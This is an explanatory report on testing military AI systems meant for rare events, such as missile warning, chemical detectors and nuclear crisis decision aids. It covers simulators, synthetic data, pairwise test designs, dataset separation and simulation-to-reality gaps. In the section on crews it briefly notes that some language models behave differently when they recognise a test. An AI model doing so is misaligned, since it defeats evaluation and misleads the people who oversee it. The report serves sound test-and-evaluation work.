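# Testing military AI systems for events that rarely or never happen

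## Which military AI systems cannot be tested on the real event, and why?

Some military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) are meant for events that are very rare or have never happened, such as a missile attack on a country's own territory, a release of nerve agent over an air base or a crisis between nuclear powers. Armed forces still have to decide whether such a system is good enough to put into service and, later, to keep there. They normally decide through test and evaluation, which means collecting evidence about how the system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. These systems have no record of performance in the real event, which would be the most direct evidence. Testers therefore use simulators, which are software or hardware that produces the inputs the system would receive during the event. They repeat the tests at intervals once the system is in service.

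The term AI covers two kinds of software. Rule-based AI follows rules that people write. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early-warning systems rely on it to identify a launch and its trajectory, with human operators checking the result. Machine-learning software derives its procedure from a large number of examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises US government test teams, treats rule-based AI as ordinary software that ordinary methods can test, and deals almost entirely with machine learning. A shortage of real events is a problem for both kinds, but a worse one for machine learning, because developers need examples to build the system as well as to evaluate it.

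### The systems and their events

Missile warning systems use readings from infrared satellites and ground radars to detect a missile launch, work out where the missile is heading and assess whether it is a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that in the United States the last step is to judge whether North America, an ally or American forces and property elsewhere are under attack. That judgment goes to the President and military leaders. To guard against false readings, the assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Machine learning is already used in this process. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, according to Mishra and Reiner.

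Missile launches are common. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the Space Force unit responsible for missile warning tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, and helped defend against more than 500 Iranian weapons. Iranian launches have continued, and *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) quotes the head of US Space Command on detecting them and warning forces in real time. But there has never been a ballistic missile attack on North America, and everyday launches do not much resemble one. They mostly happen one at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, although the numbers have grown since Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at US forces in Iraq in January 2020.

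Missile defence fire control uses the same sort of data to work out when to launch interceptors, and at what. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the American system for defending the homeland. Sensors feed the fire control system, which launches one or more interceptors, and each interceptor releases a vehicle that steers itself into the warhead. The United States had 44 of these interceptors in 2021. None has ever been used against a hostile missile, because nobody has fired a long-range missile at the country. This lack of real experience does not extend to regional missile defence. Collins (2026), the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the agency's systems had been used in combat in the past year.

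Detectors of chemical, biological or nuclear attack distinguish an attack from something harmless. People put on masks when a chemical alarm sounds, and commanders use nuclear detectors to learn that a weapon has gone off. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the sensors the United States keeps in orbit to detect nuclear explosions, based on a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and sarin killed large numbers of civilians in Syria in 2013, but any particular base can expect to go decades without a chemical attack. Biological attacks are rarer, and nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in August 1945.

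Decision aids for nuclear or other extreme crises would sort intelligence collected elsewhere, say what it probably means and perhaps suggest courses of action. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for them in a January 2025 debate. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so software that recognises patterns and works out flight paths faster leaves the President more time to think. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. These aids therefore only advise, but bad advice with twenty minutes left could do great harm. Nuclear crises have been few and unlike one another, and none since 1945 has ended in nuclear use.

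### Why ordinary evaluation fails

By contrast, a surveillance drone whose software picks out vehicles on camera can be tested on the real event, because it films vehicles every day. Developers can keep part of the footage out of training (10 to 30 per cent is typical, according to the Department of Defense guidebook) and measure how many vehicles the software finds in it. Outside testers can hold a further portion that the developers have never seen, known as an independent test set. If the software does badly in snow, developers will learn this from the next week's flights, which will also supply the images they need to fix it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a similar civilian process, in which fleets of self-driving cars keep collecting data on the road and developers use it to refine the software. Some of the cars select data from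 moments when the software and the driver disagree.

Testers have no footage of an attack that has not happened, so they cannot set any aside for testing. With physical equipment, they can often test on the nearest thing to the event, such as a practice launch, and reason from there. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly between the speeds at which pilots have flown it, except near the speed of sound, where physics predicts the change. The Department of Defense guidebook argues that testers cannot count on this with machine learning, because small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output and usually no theory predicts where. A model that tracks single launches perfectly may fail to track two hundred at once.

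Testers also cannot stage the event. Releasing nerve agent over a working base would kill the people the detector is meant to protect, and testers cannot launch a full-scale missile attack on their own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans any use of chemical weapons, and a 1963 treaty bans its members from setting off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Laboratories may expose a detector to small amounts of real agent in a sealed chamber, but this tests only the sensor, without the wind, smoke and frightened operators of a real attack.

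Opponents also have good reason to hide what their weapons look like. Testers can photograph trucks to test a drone's camera, but they cannot get another country's newest warheads and decoys. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense's standing instruction on simulators, gives the Defense Intelligence Agency final authority over whether foreign weapons are represented accurately in American simulators. Testers therefore often have to rely on intelligence estimates instead of measurements.

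Even a long peacetime record without errors is weaker evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis than it seems. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, argued against Mineiro in the debate that Breaking Defense reports. He said that there are, thankfully, no training data for nuclear war. He found it especially insidious that a warning system could be accurate for years and then fail when a crisis produced conditions it had never encountered. By then, he said, its operators would have learned to trust it and stopped thinking for themselves.

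Scharre also held that AI, unlike people, cannot adapt to novelty. That is too sweeping for the AI of late 2026, and people have no experience of fighting a nuclear war with modern weapons either. But his argument does not depend on this claim. Even if a system would cope well in a crisis, nobody could learn this from its peacetime record, because the record contains no crises. Mineiro's main point was that forces that trust AI with satellite images and intercepted messages should also use it for nuclear warning. This argument is strongest for tasks for which real data exist, such as working out a flight path, and weakest for judging what an opponent means by a launch.

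### The testers' terms

American military testing has traditionally had two stages. Developmental tests run throughout the design work and check whether the parts, and then the whole system, meet their technical specifications. Operational tests check whether the whole system does its job with its real users, under conditions as close to real use as possible. The National Academies explain that an Air Force system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. They also think this sharp division suits AI badly, since a learned model needs retraining and retesting after it enters service. The Department of Defense now has a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). For rare events, the operational test is harder than the developmental one. A developmental tester can feed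 simulated readings to a detector on a bench, but an operational tester may not be able to come very close to real use when that means a nuclear attack.

Since so much rests on simulators, the official words for checking them matter. The Department of Defense instruction defines three:

- Verification is checking that a simulator matches its developers' own description and specifications.
- Validation is determining how accurately it represents the real world, given what people intend to use it for.
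- Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

A simulated gas cloud might follow its designers' equations exactly, and so pass verification, but drift in a way that no real cloud does, and so fail validation. Accrediting the simulation for training soldiers would not cover using it to test a detector. Verification, validation and accreditation also apply to the AI systems themselves and to their data, including synthetic data, which come from a simulator or a generative model rather than from recordings of the world.

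"Validation" has another meaning in machine learning, where a validation dataset is a set of examples that developers use to tune the model during training. The Department of Defense guidebook uses both senses, sometimes on the same page. Confusing them can do harm, because a contractor who reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on data used to tune it, which is no evidence that it is fit for a mission. It is safest to use "validation" alone only for the official sense and to call the tuning set the "validation dataset".

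Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate (also called recall, or probability of detection) is the share of events that it reports. The false alarm rate is the share of inputs without an event that it wrongly reports as events. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless when events are rare. The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates this with a model that always answers that terrorists are not about to attack, which is 99.99999 per cent accurate but has a detection rate of zero.

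### A detector of chemical agents

The same Department of Defense guidebook illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical system that periodically samples the air and uses machine learning to decide whether it contains a chemical agent. If the contract rewards the developer only for a high detection rate, training will penalize the model heavily for every missed attack and hardly at all for a false alarm. The model will learn to raise the alarm on weaker signs, some of which come from exhaust fumes or cleaning fluid. Its detection rate will rise, and would be perfect if it raised the alarm on every sample, but its false alarm rate will rise too, possibly until nobody can use the system.

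Counting both kinds of error is better, but it does not remove the choice. Training might minimise a sum such as

*a* × (missed attacks) + *b* × (false alarms),

and someone has to pick *a* and *b*. The guidebook warns that the developers' weights may not be the ones that commanders would choose. Standard scores do not help much. The F1 score, a common one, gives equal importance to the detection rate and to precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, and few commanders would be indifferent between two detectors just because their F1 scores match. The guidebook suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties and plot the results, so that the people who will live with the alarms can see what each gain in detection costs. The point on the curve that looks like the best compromise to an engineer may not be the best one for the mission.

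Missile warning involves the same trade-off, and the US military has handled it in two ways. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, warning crews can adjust the balance between doing their task and issuing anomalous reports, but can never eliminate the risk of such reports. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, commanders chose speed and accepted more false reports because the troops have little time to take cover. For an attack on the homeland, where a false report could help to start a nuclear war, the instruction requires unambiguous warning.

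The guidebook gives no numbers for its chemical detector. The following are assumptions, picked to make the arithmetic easy, and do not describe any real device:

- The detector takes one air sample a minute, which makes 525,600 a year.
- Its detection rate is 95 per cent, so it would report 95 attacks out of 100.
- It gives one false alarm per 100,000 samples without an attack.
- The base where it stands suffers one attack in 50 years.

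The detector's owners could check its false alarm figure by leaving it switched on. Every quiet day adds live background data (real inputs recorded when no attack is under way), and at the assumed rate they would get about five false alarms a year. On a base that is attacked once in 50 years, the 95 per cent detection figure has to come from simulated attacks or from laboratory work with small amounts of agent, so its reliability depends on how closely those tests resemble a real attack.

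## How are synthetic scenarios made and used in a test?

A simulated attack starts from what someone knows or guesses about an opponent's weapons, and it ends as a mark for or against the system. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Skies*, engineers at an American defence contractor, describe how the armed forces usually do the early part of this work for air and missile defence. With the later part added, a test of missile warning software goes roughly as follows:

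1. Intelligence analysts collect what they know about a foreign missile, such as its range and how brightly its engine burns.
2. Engineers build a computer model of the missile, known as a threat model. It has adjustable parameters (launch site, angle of climb, number of decoys), and the engineers calibrate it against data from flight tests.
3. Testers choose values for these parameters and for the surroundings. The result is a scenario, for example forty missiles from two sites on a cloudy night with one radar out of order.
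4. A simulator works out what each satellite and radar would register, second by second.
5. The software under test receives these readings in place of real ones and produces its output, such as forty tracks with a predicted target for each.
6. Testers compare the output with the right answer and record a score.

An early mistake affects every later step, and the intelligence is often limited. Grimes and colleagues explain that a main source of evidence about a threat is a recording of raw sensor data, mostly radar returns, from one event. Infrared satellites may add a brief flash of heat, but this reveals little about how the weapon behaves over a whole flight. Engineers fill in the rest, which leaves a lot of uncertainty in the model. Accreditation then takes months, while an opponent can change a drone's payload or parts within weeks. The delay probably matters less for intercontinental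 missiles, which take years to develop, although their decoys could change much faster.

Testers also have to decide where the simulated readings enter the system. In a software-in-the-loop test, the real code runs on a simulated platform. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment such as a radar's signal processor runs against a simulated environment. A software test of the chemical detector could process a year's 525,600 air samples in an afternoon, but it would not reveal a clogged air inlet.

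### Making the inputs

Physics simulation calculates the event from known laws. For a gas cloud, the textbook formula for a steady release at ground level gives the average concentration directly downwind as

*C* = *Q* / (π *u w h*),

where *Q* is the amount released per second, *u* is the wind speed, and *w* and *h* measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration. The trouble is that this is an average. A real cloud arrives in puffs with cleaner air in between, and a detector that samples once a minute may catch a puff or a gap. More detailed simulations calculate the puffs as well, but they take far longer.

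Simulating missiles is also slow. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Missile Defense Modeling and Simulation* (2025) reports that the Missile Defense Agency's physics simulators produce only enough data on threat missiles for minimum test coverage, and too little to stress components properly. C3 AI, a software company that sells a remedy, worked with the agency on generative models, which learn the patterns in a large set of examples and produce new examples. One model learned from more than 250,000 missile trajectories, and another from over 390 million data points on how bright a missile looks to an infrared sensor from different angles. A user picks a range of parameters and gets trajectories and infrared signatures within minutes or hours, where the old method took weeks or months.

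C3 AI says its system produces a thousand times more data for a given scenario. The extra data doesn't add a thousand times more knowledge, because the system's inputs include the results of high-fidelity simulations. If the physics simulator models a decoy incorrectly, the generative model will repeat the error.

Generative models can also make backgrounds. Radar picks up clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves, rain and birds. A model trained on radar recordings of the sea can produce hours of new clutter in which testers can hide a simulated missile. But the model learns unusual seas less well because the recordings contain few storms, and testers most need the rare echo that looks like a missile.

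Alternatively, testers can record a real background and simulate only the event. Airports do this with their X-ray screeners, who might otherwise go a whole career without seeing a bomb. Software called threat image projection inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's real bag, and a message afterwards reveals that it was a test. For the chemical detector, the calculation might be

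simulated reading = recorded background + *c* × (signature of the agent),

where *c* is the concentration. All the exhaust fumes and cleaning fluid in the test are then real. But the sum assumes that the agent and the background do not affect each other. In one common type of detector, vapours compete for a limited supply of electric charge, so exhaust fumes can shrink the agent's signal. A test based on simple addition would then make the detector look better than it is.

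Some tests put a harmless physical stand-in in front of the sensor. Testers of chemical detectors release substances that resemble an agent in the property the sensor measures but are far less toxic. Methyl salicylate, the oil of wintergreen in muscle rubs, stands in for mustard gas. Missile defence tests use target missiles. In May 2017 the Missile Defense Agency launched an intercontinental-range target from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and destroyed it with an interceptor from California. Such tests are few because each one uses up an expensive target. Stand-ins also resemble the real thing only partly, and a learned model may rely on a feature that only the stand-in has. A detector trained on methyl salicylate, for example, may miss mustard gas.

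Exercises can mix live forces (real people with real equipment), virtual ones (real people in simulators) and constructive ones (computer-generated people and equipment). The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires test strategies to include simulation, such as these mixtures, for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Grimes and colleagues describe a version called sim-over-live, in which people engage simulated targets alongside physical ones. For example, a radar crew might track two real aircraft and two hundred simulated missiles. This is about as close as testers can get to an operational test of a mass missile attack, and it lets them safely see what a crew does when half its sensors fail. However, the crew knows that no missile will land, and the computer-generated enemy can do only what its programmers thought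 of.

### Choosing the scenarios

Testers of the chemical detector might decide that ten factors matter: the agent, the amount, how it is spread, the distance, the wind, the temperature, the humidity, the terrain, other vapours in the air and the age of the sensor. If each has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all might take a day with the software alone, but it would take two years with real hardware that samples the air once a minute.

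A covering design reduces the number by guaranteeing only that combinations of a few factors appear. In a pairwise design, every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. NIST, the American standards institute, explains the idea with four factors of two levels each, which have 16 combinations but need only five runs. With factors from the chemical detector, its design looks like this:

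| Run | Wind | Temperature | Background air | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Cold | Clean | New |
| 2 | Calm | Hot | Exhaust fumes | Old |
| 3 | Strong | Cold | Exhaust fumes | Old |
| 4 | Strong | Hot | Clean | Old |
| 5 | Strong | Hot | Exhaust fumes | New |

Any two columns include all four combinations of their values, but some combinations of three are missing. For example, no run has calm wind, cold air and exhaust fumes together, which is what a base gets on a winter morning when drivers warm up their engines. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a similar example from computing, in which four runs cover every pair of values for three settings, but none combines Windows, an Intel processor and the internet protocol IPv6.

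Ten factors with four levels each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so a pairwise design must cover 720 combinations. A single run covers 45 of them, one from each pair. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists a design that covers all 720 in 24 runs. This is close to the minimum, because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) proves by computer search that seven four-level factors need 21 runs, and ten cannot need fewer.

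Using only 24 runs saves a great deal of testing, but it leaves more than 60 per cent of the combinations of three factors untested. There are 7,680 such combinations and each run covers 120, so 24 runs cover at most 2,880. The smallest designs that Colbourn and colleagues list need 112 runs to cover all combinations of three factors and 508 to cover all combinations of four. In general, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of levels and *t* the size of the combinations, so adding a factor requires few extra runs but covering larger combinations requires many more.

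Combinatorial testing suits ordinary programs better than learned models. According to NIST, studies of most software packages found that combinations of no more than six settings were enough to expose all errors. In an ordinary program, a fault sits in a particular piece of code, and a few settings usually decide whether the program reaches it. Learned models do not fail in this way, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many of them. The Department of Defense manual's term for combinatorial testing, "pseudo-exhaustive", therefore overstates how thoroughly it tests machine learning.

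A covering design is still a good start, because it needs relatively few runs and includes combinations that testers would not have thought to try. However, it leaves out any factor that testers did not list and any value between the chosen levels. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, warn that testers may overlook critical scenarios because the full range of operational situations is hard to represent. Covering designs also ignore how likely each combination is, so a very rare condition may get as many runs as a common one.

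After the first runs, testers can use adaptive sampling, which concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, since another easy success teaches them little. Explosives laboratories have used it since the 1940s to find out how hard a knock sets off an explosive. A technician drops a weight on a sample, then makes the next drop from slightly lower if the sample exploded, or slightly higher if it didn't. The drops soon cluster around the height at which half the samples explode.

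The gain in precision can be large. Suppose the chemical detector misses everything below some unknown concentration between 0 and 1,000 units and catches everything above it. Ten evenly spaced tests would locate the threshold to within about 90 units, while ten tests that each halve the remaining range would locate it to within one unit. When there are several factors and the detector catches only some samples near the threshold, software fits a statistical model to the results so far and estimates the chance of detection for every combination of factors. It then tests a combination for which that chance is close to 50 per cent or very uncertain, updates the estimates and repeats. Seif and colleagues describe a related program, DeepTest, which searches through realistic changes to an image, such as to its brightness or rotation, for cases that challenge a neural network.

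The search may stay near the first boundary it finds. A learned model may also fail in a small set of conditions far from that boundary that look easy, so it is wise to reserve some runs for randomly chosen scenarios. Testers can't read a failure rate off the search results, because the search selects scenarios to find failures. Estimating how often a rare failure would happen requires other methods.

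### Deciding on the right answer

Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. Seif and colleagues note that a comprehensive oracle is often infeasible for machine learning. For ordinary software, testers can sometimes calculate the expected result of each test from a formal model of the program (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010). But nobody has a formal model of how nerve agent behaves on a windy airfield, let alone of what a foreign government means by a missile launch.

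A simulator can produce both the test data for a detector and the correct labels. Whoever simulates a gas attack knows which air samples contain the agent, so labelling them takes no extra work. Grimes and colleagues compare labelled data to flashcards, with the question on the front and the answer on the back. Testers still have to decide how to label samples from the edge of the cloud, where the concentration fades towards zero. If any trace counts as an attack, the detector will seem to miss a great deal, but counting only dangerous concentrations means that a usefully early alarm will be scored as false.

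A decision aid for a nuclear crisis is harder to score. Testers can decide what the opponent in a simulated crisis intends, but that does not settle what a good adviser should have concluded from the evidence available at the time. For that, they may turn to a panel of experts, such as retired officers and specialists on the country concerned. The experts should read the case file separately and write down their judgments before they see the AI's, which may sway them. If the panel is evenly divided, testers should record that the case has no agreed answer. Even a unanimous panel may be wrong, since none of its members has been through a nuclear attack.

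Doctrine, the official principles by which armed forces operate, determines the correct answer in some scenarios. American missile warning uses two independent kinds of sensor, so a tool that reported a confirmed attack from radar data alone would fail, even if missiles were on their way. This scoring is clear and repeatable, but it measures whether the tool follows the rules, and the rules may not suit a crisis that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

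Testers can also compare systems without knowing the right answer. The Department of Defense manual calls this differential testing, which it defines as comparing similar implementations and treating any inconsistency as a sign of a fault. If two chemical detectors raise the alarm and a third does not, testers can investigate why they disagree. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that all three make, which is quite likely if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. Testers can also look for inconsistency in a single detector. If adding more agent to a sample turns its alarm off, something is wrong, whatever the right threshold may be.

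### Who may see which data

A good score means little if the developers have already seen the questions. The Department of Defense manual therefore distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and tune its settings | Developers and testers |
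| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model on the same data | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers evaluate how the model would perform in operation | Testers, but not developers |

The manual forbids using training data to evaluate operational performance. The validation set comes from the same population as the training data, and the test set may too. The independent test set must not share any items with the training, validation or test sets. It has to draw on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should include both new and familiar kinds of examples. The programme manager and the testing organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the set.

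An independent test set may be entirely real, entirely synthetic or a mix of the two. Test plans must define which data are real and which are synthetic at the time of the test. They must also explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including differences in their sources and the conditions they cover. Without this information, a commander who reads that a detector found 95 per cent of attacks could not tell whether it had ever been exposed to real nerve agent.

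The manual also says the independent set should grow more comprehensive over time, and recommends that requirements and test plans define how. Besides improving coverage, testers need new cases to replace old ones, because a case is no longer unseen once they have described the failure in enough detail for the developers to fix it.

These rules still allow two datasets with no items in common to come from the same simulator, which is a serious problem for rare events. If the simulator makes every gas cloud too smooth, developers will train the detector on smooth clouds, testers will test it on other smooth clouds, and it will pass. Separate datasets help much less than they seem to unless the testers also have a separate simulator, or at least some real measurements.

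The manual explicitly covers missile defence and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it does not cover a crisis adviser built on a language model. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, publishes a list called *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The list has entries up to July 2026 and shows no changes to the manual since it came out.

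### A test of the chemical detector

Suppose an air force wants to test the chemical detector before buying it. All the numbers are invented. Intelligence analysts name four agents that an opponent might use and four ways of spreading them, and engineers build a threat model that simulates how the cloud from each release moves. The testers record the air at three bases through a summer and a winter. They give the developers the recordings from two bases and keep those from the third for the independent test set. The testers and developers also use different cloud simulators. In a sealed chamber, a laboratory exposes the sensor to small amounts of real agent, alone and mixed with exhaust fumes, to measure the agent's signature and find out whether the fumes weaken it.

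The testers take the 24 attacks from the 24-run pairwise design and insert each one into 20 stretches of recorded air from the third base that match the attack's weather and fumes, which makes 480 simulated attacks. They count a detection if the alarm goes off within three minutes of the air becoming dangerous. The detector catches 444 attacks, or 92.5 per cent. To measure the false alarm rate, they play the rest of the third base's recordings to the software and count the alarms.

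Of the 36 missed attacks, 28 come from two runs, both with freezing air and heavy exhaust fumes. The detector missed 70 per cent of the attacks in those two runs and under 2 per cent in the others. The testers cannot yet be sure that the cold and fumes are the cause, since the two runs may have something else in common. They therefore use adaptive sampling for another 100 runs, varying only the temperature, the fumes and the concentration of agent. In these runs, the detector needs about four times as much agent in freezing, fume-filled air as in clean, mild air. This is consistent with the chamber measurements, in which the agent's signal is weaker when fumes are present.

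In their report, the testers label the attacks as synthetic signals in real background data and list the chamber exposures separately as real. They tell the developers about the weakness and add new winter cases to the independent set to replace the ones they disclosed. They also warn against reading the 92.5 per cent as the chance of detecting a real attack, because it is an average over scenarios that they chose for variety. The detection rate might be higher at a desert base with few vehicles and much lower at an Arctic base with many trucks, and an opponent who learned of the weakness would wait for a cold morning to attack.

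## How can synthetic data misrepresent real conditions?

A system's simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between its performance on simulated inputs and on real ones. The chemical detector in the invented test caught 92.5 per cent of the simulated attacks. If it would catch only 70 per cent of real ones, its gap is 22.5 percentage points. Nobody can measure the gap for an event that has never happened, so most of the evidence comes from things that exist but are difficult to record, especially military vehicles in radar images.

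These images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. ("Synthetic" describes the antenna, and the pictures are real.) The usual benchmark is MSTAR, a public set of measured images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, about 1,300 measured images of ten kinds of vehicle, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that recognition software needs more labelled images than developers can afford to collect, so they turn to simulation, which introduces assumptions into the data.

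### Clean inputs, missing backgrounds and broken sensors

Simulated data are often tidier than real data. Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the US Marine Corps, told a conference in February 2026 that laboratories train prototypes on very clean, well-organised synthetic data. He said the systems often work badly once deployed because real data are messy and keep changing. *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026) reports his remarks without figures.

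*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, describes an attempt to recognise sea mines in 1,299 real sonar images from the Finnish Navy. The images showed mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks on the cluttered bed of the Baltic. The team merged mines and mine-like objects into one category, to match naval procedure, and combined three models, which together classified 73.29 per cent of the images correctly. Vasankari notes that studies with cleaner or synthetic data report higher accuracy. But those studies used other images, and 1,299 is a small number to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clutter.

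A simulator may also get the target right but leave out its surroundings. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so the ground changes how the vehicle looks on radar. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry simulated the same 21,600 views of ten vehicles on different kinds of ground. They trained recognition models on each version and tested them all on real MSTAR images. Models whose training images lacked the bounces were right 77.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.4 per cent with flat ground and to between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent with rough ground, depending on how rough it was.

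Synthetic data for chemical detection can also be unrealistic if the simulator models only the pure chemical, because other substances in a sample change the reading. *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes work with a standard laboratory instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass, showing each substance as a set of peaks. Fuel, solvents, soil and building materials add peaks of their own, move others and raise the background noise, which weakens detection and causes false alarms. The choice of solvent also affects the reading. In samples of one hazardous chemical, the total area of the peaks was about 35 per cent larger with ethanol than with methylene chloride.

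Sensors also age and break, but a simulated sensor does so only if an engineer programs it to. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, a study of fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants, simulated a plant in normal operation and replaced some of the readings with those of a faulty sensor, so that the data resembled an accident although the plant was fine. *Synthetic benchmarks for machine olfaction* (Ziyatdinov and Perera, 2015) provides simulated gas sensor data with sensor damage at five levels of difficulty. Without such cases, the chemical detector's test would show only how well it works when new.

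### Shortcuts and missing combinations

A machine-learning model uses whatever separates the categories in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR radar image and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could do this because each vehicle stood in the same place when the training and test images were taken.

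A newer set, with 40 civilian vehicles in several kinds of scenery, has a similar flaw. A network given images without the vehicles still got 63.3 per cent right, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on the simple scenes but only 22.8 per cent on the cluttered ones. A network given only the vehicles reached 30.8 per cent on the cluttered scenes, so including the background had reduced accuracy there.

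Simulators can also introduce shortcuts. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that the simulated images in SAMPLE show the ground as a uniform rough surface, with noticeably different brightness and graininess from the ground in measured images. A model can learn to rely on details of that surface that real ground doesn't have.

For rare events, the danger is even greater when the quiet data are real and the attacks are simulated. Suppose the software that inserts nerve agent into the chemical detector's recordings also smooths them slightly. Every attack in the training data is then a little smoother than every quiet sample, so the detector can score almost perfectly by reacting to smoothness, but it would miss a real attack. Developers can make this less likely by inserting harmless vapours with the same software, so that its traces appear in both categories.

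Synthetic data can omit conditions because nobody recorded them or thought of them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which researchers built simulators of a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data that contained no falls. When they trained control programs in these simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. When physics determined the outcome instead, the robot fell in all 80 episodes under the same programs. The simulators had been accurate on recordings kept out of training, but those contained no falls either. Another version, built from the same data, erred the other way and predicted a fall in every episode.

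A generative model of missile tracks or gas clouds could fail in the same way if it were trained only on peacetime examples. Physics-based simulators can calculate conditions that nobody has recorded, but only if testers specify them. Testers might reasonably simulate burning fuel, a power cut and a damaged sensor one at a time, because these are separate events in peacetime. But an enemy who fires chemical weapons at an air base will probably use conventional explosives too, which could cause all three in the same minute.

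### Opponents and crews

Simulated opponents follow a script, so synthetic data can miss how a real opponent would study the detector and change plans. An attacker might set off false alarms every night until the base's crew stops putting on masks, and only then use nerve agent. A test that examined each night separately would find nothing unusual.

Opponents can also use simulators. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies deceptions that an attacker designs with only synthetic radar images, without access to the defender's recordings, and then tries on models trained on measured images. At least two of the models in the study identified every unaltered measured image correctly, but such a score is not evidence that a model can cope with altered images.

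Crews behave differently in a drill because they expect something to happen. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. An exercise with five attacks in a day therefore makes a crew look more vigilant than it would be after years of waiting. Mistakes also have less serious consequences in a drill. A crew might relay an alarm within 40 seconds when it knows that nobody will retaliate, but spend ten minutes checking it when somebody might. Surprise drills reduce this difference, but they can teach crews that every alarm is probably another drill. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The radar experiments involve no crews, so they can't be used to estimate how large these effects are.

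### Why testing on the same simulator hides the errors

Developers who train and test a system on the same simulator cannot see any of these problems, because the test data share the training data's flaws. A detector trained on overly smooth gas clouds, for example, passes a test on other smooth clouds. Developers will also miss the flaw in a simulated opponent who never adapts or a simulated crew that always reacts in 40 seconds. Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the simulated score but does not reduce the gap between simulated and real performance.

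In the French experiment with different kinds of ground, Camus and colleagues also tested their models on new simulated images, which they had altered slightly to imitate the gap between simulated and real images. Models trained on a mixture of grounds averaged 93.6 per cent on these images and about 87 per cent on real ones. A buyer who saw only the simulated result would expect roughly half as many mistakes as the models make on real images.

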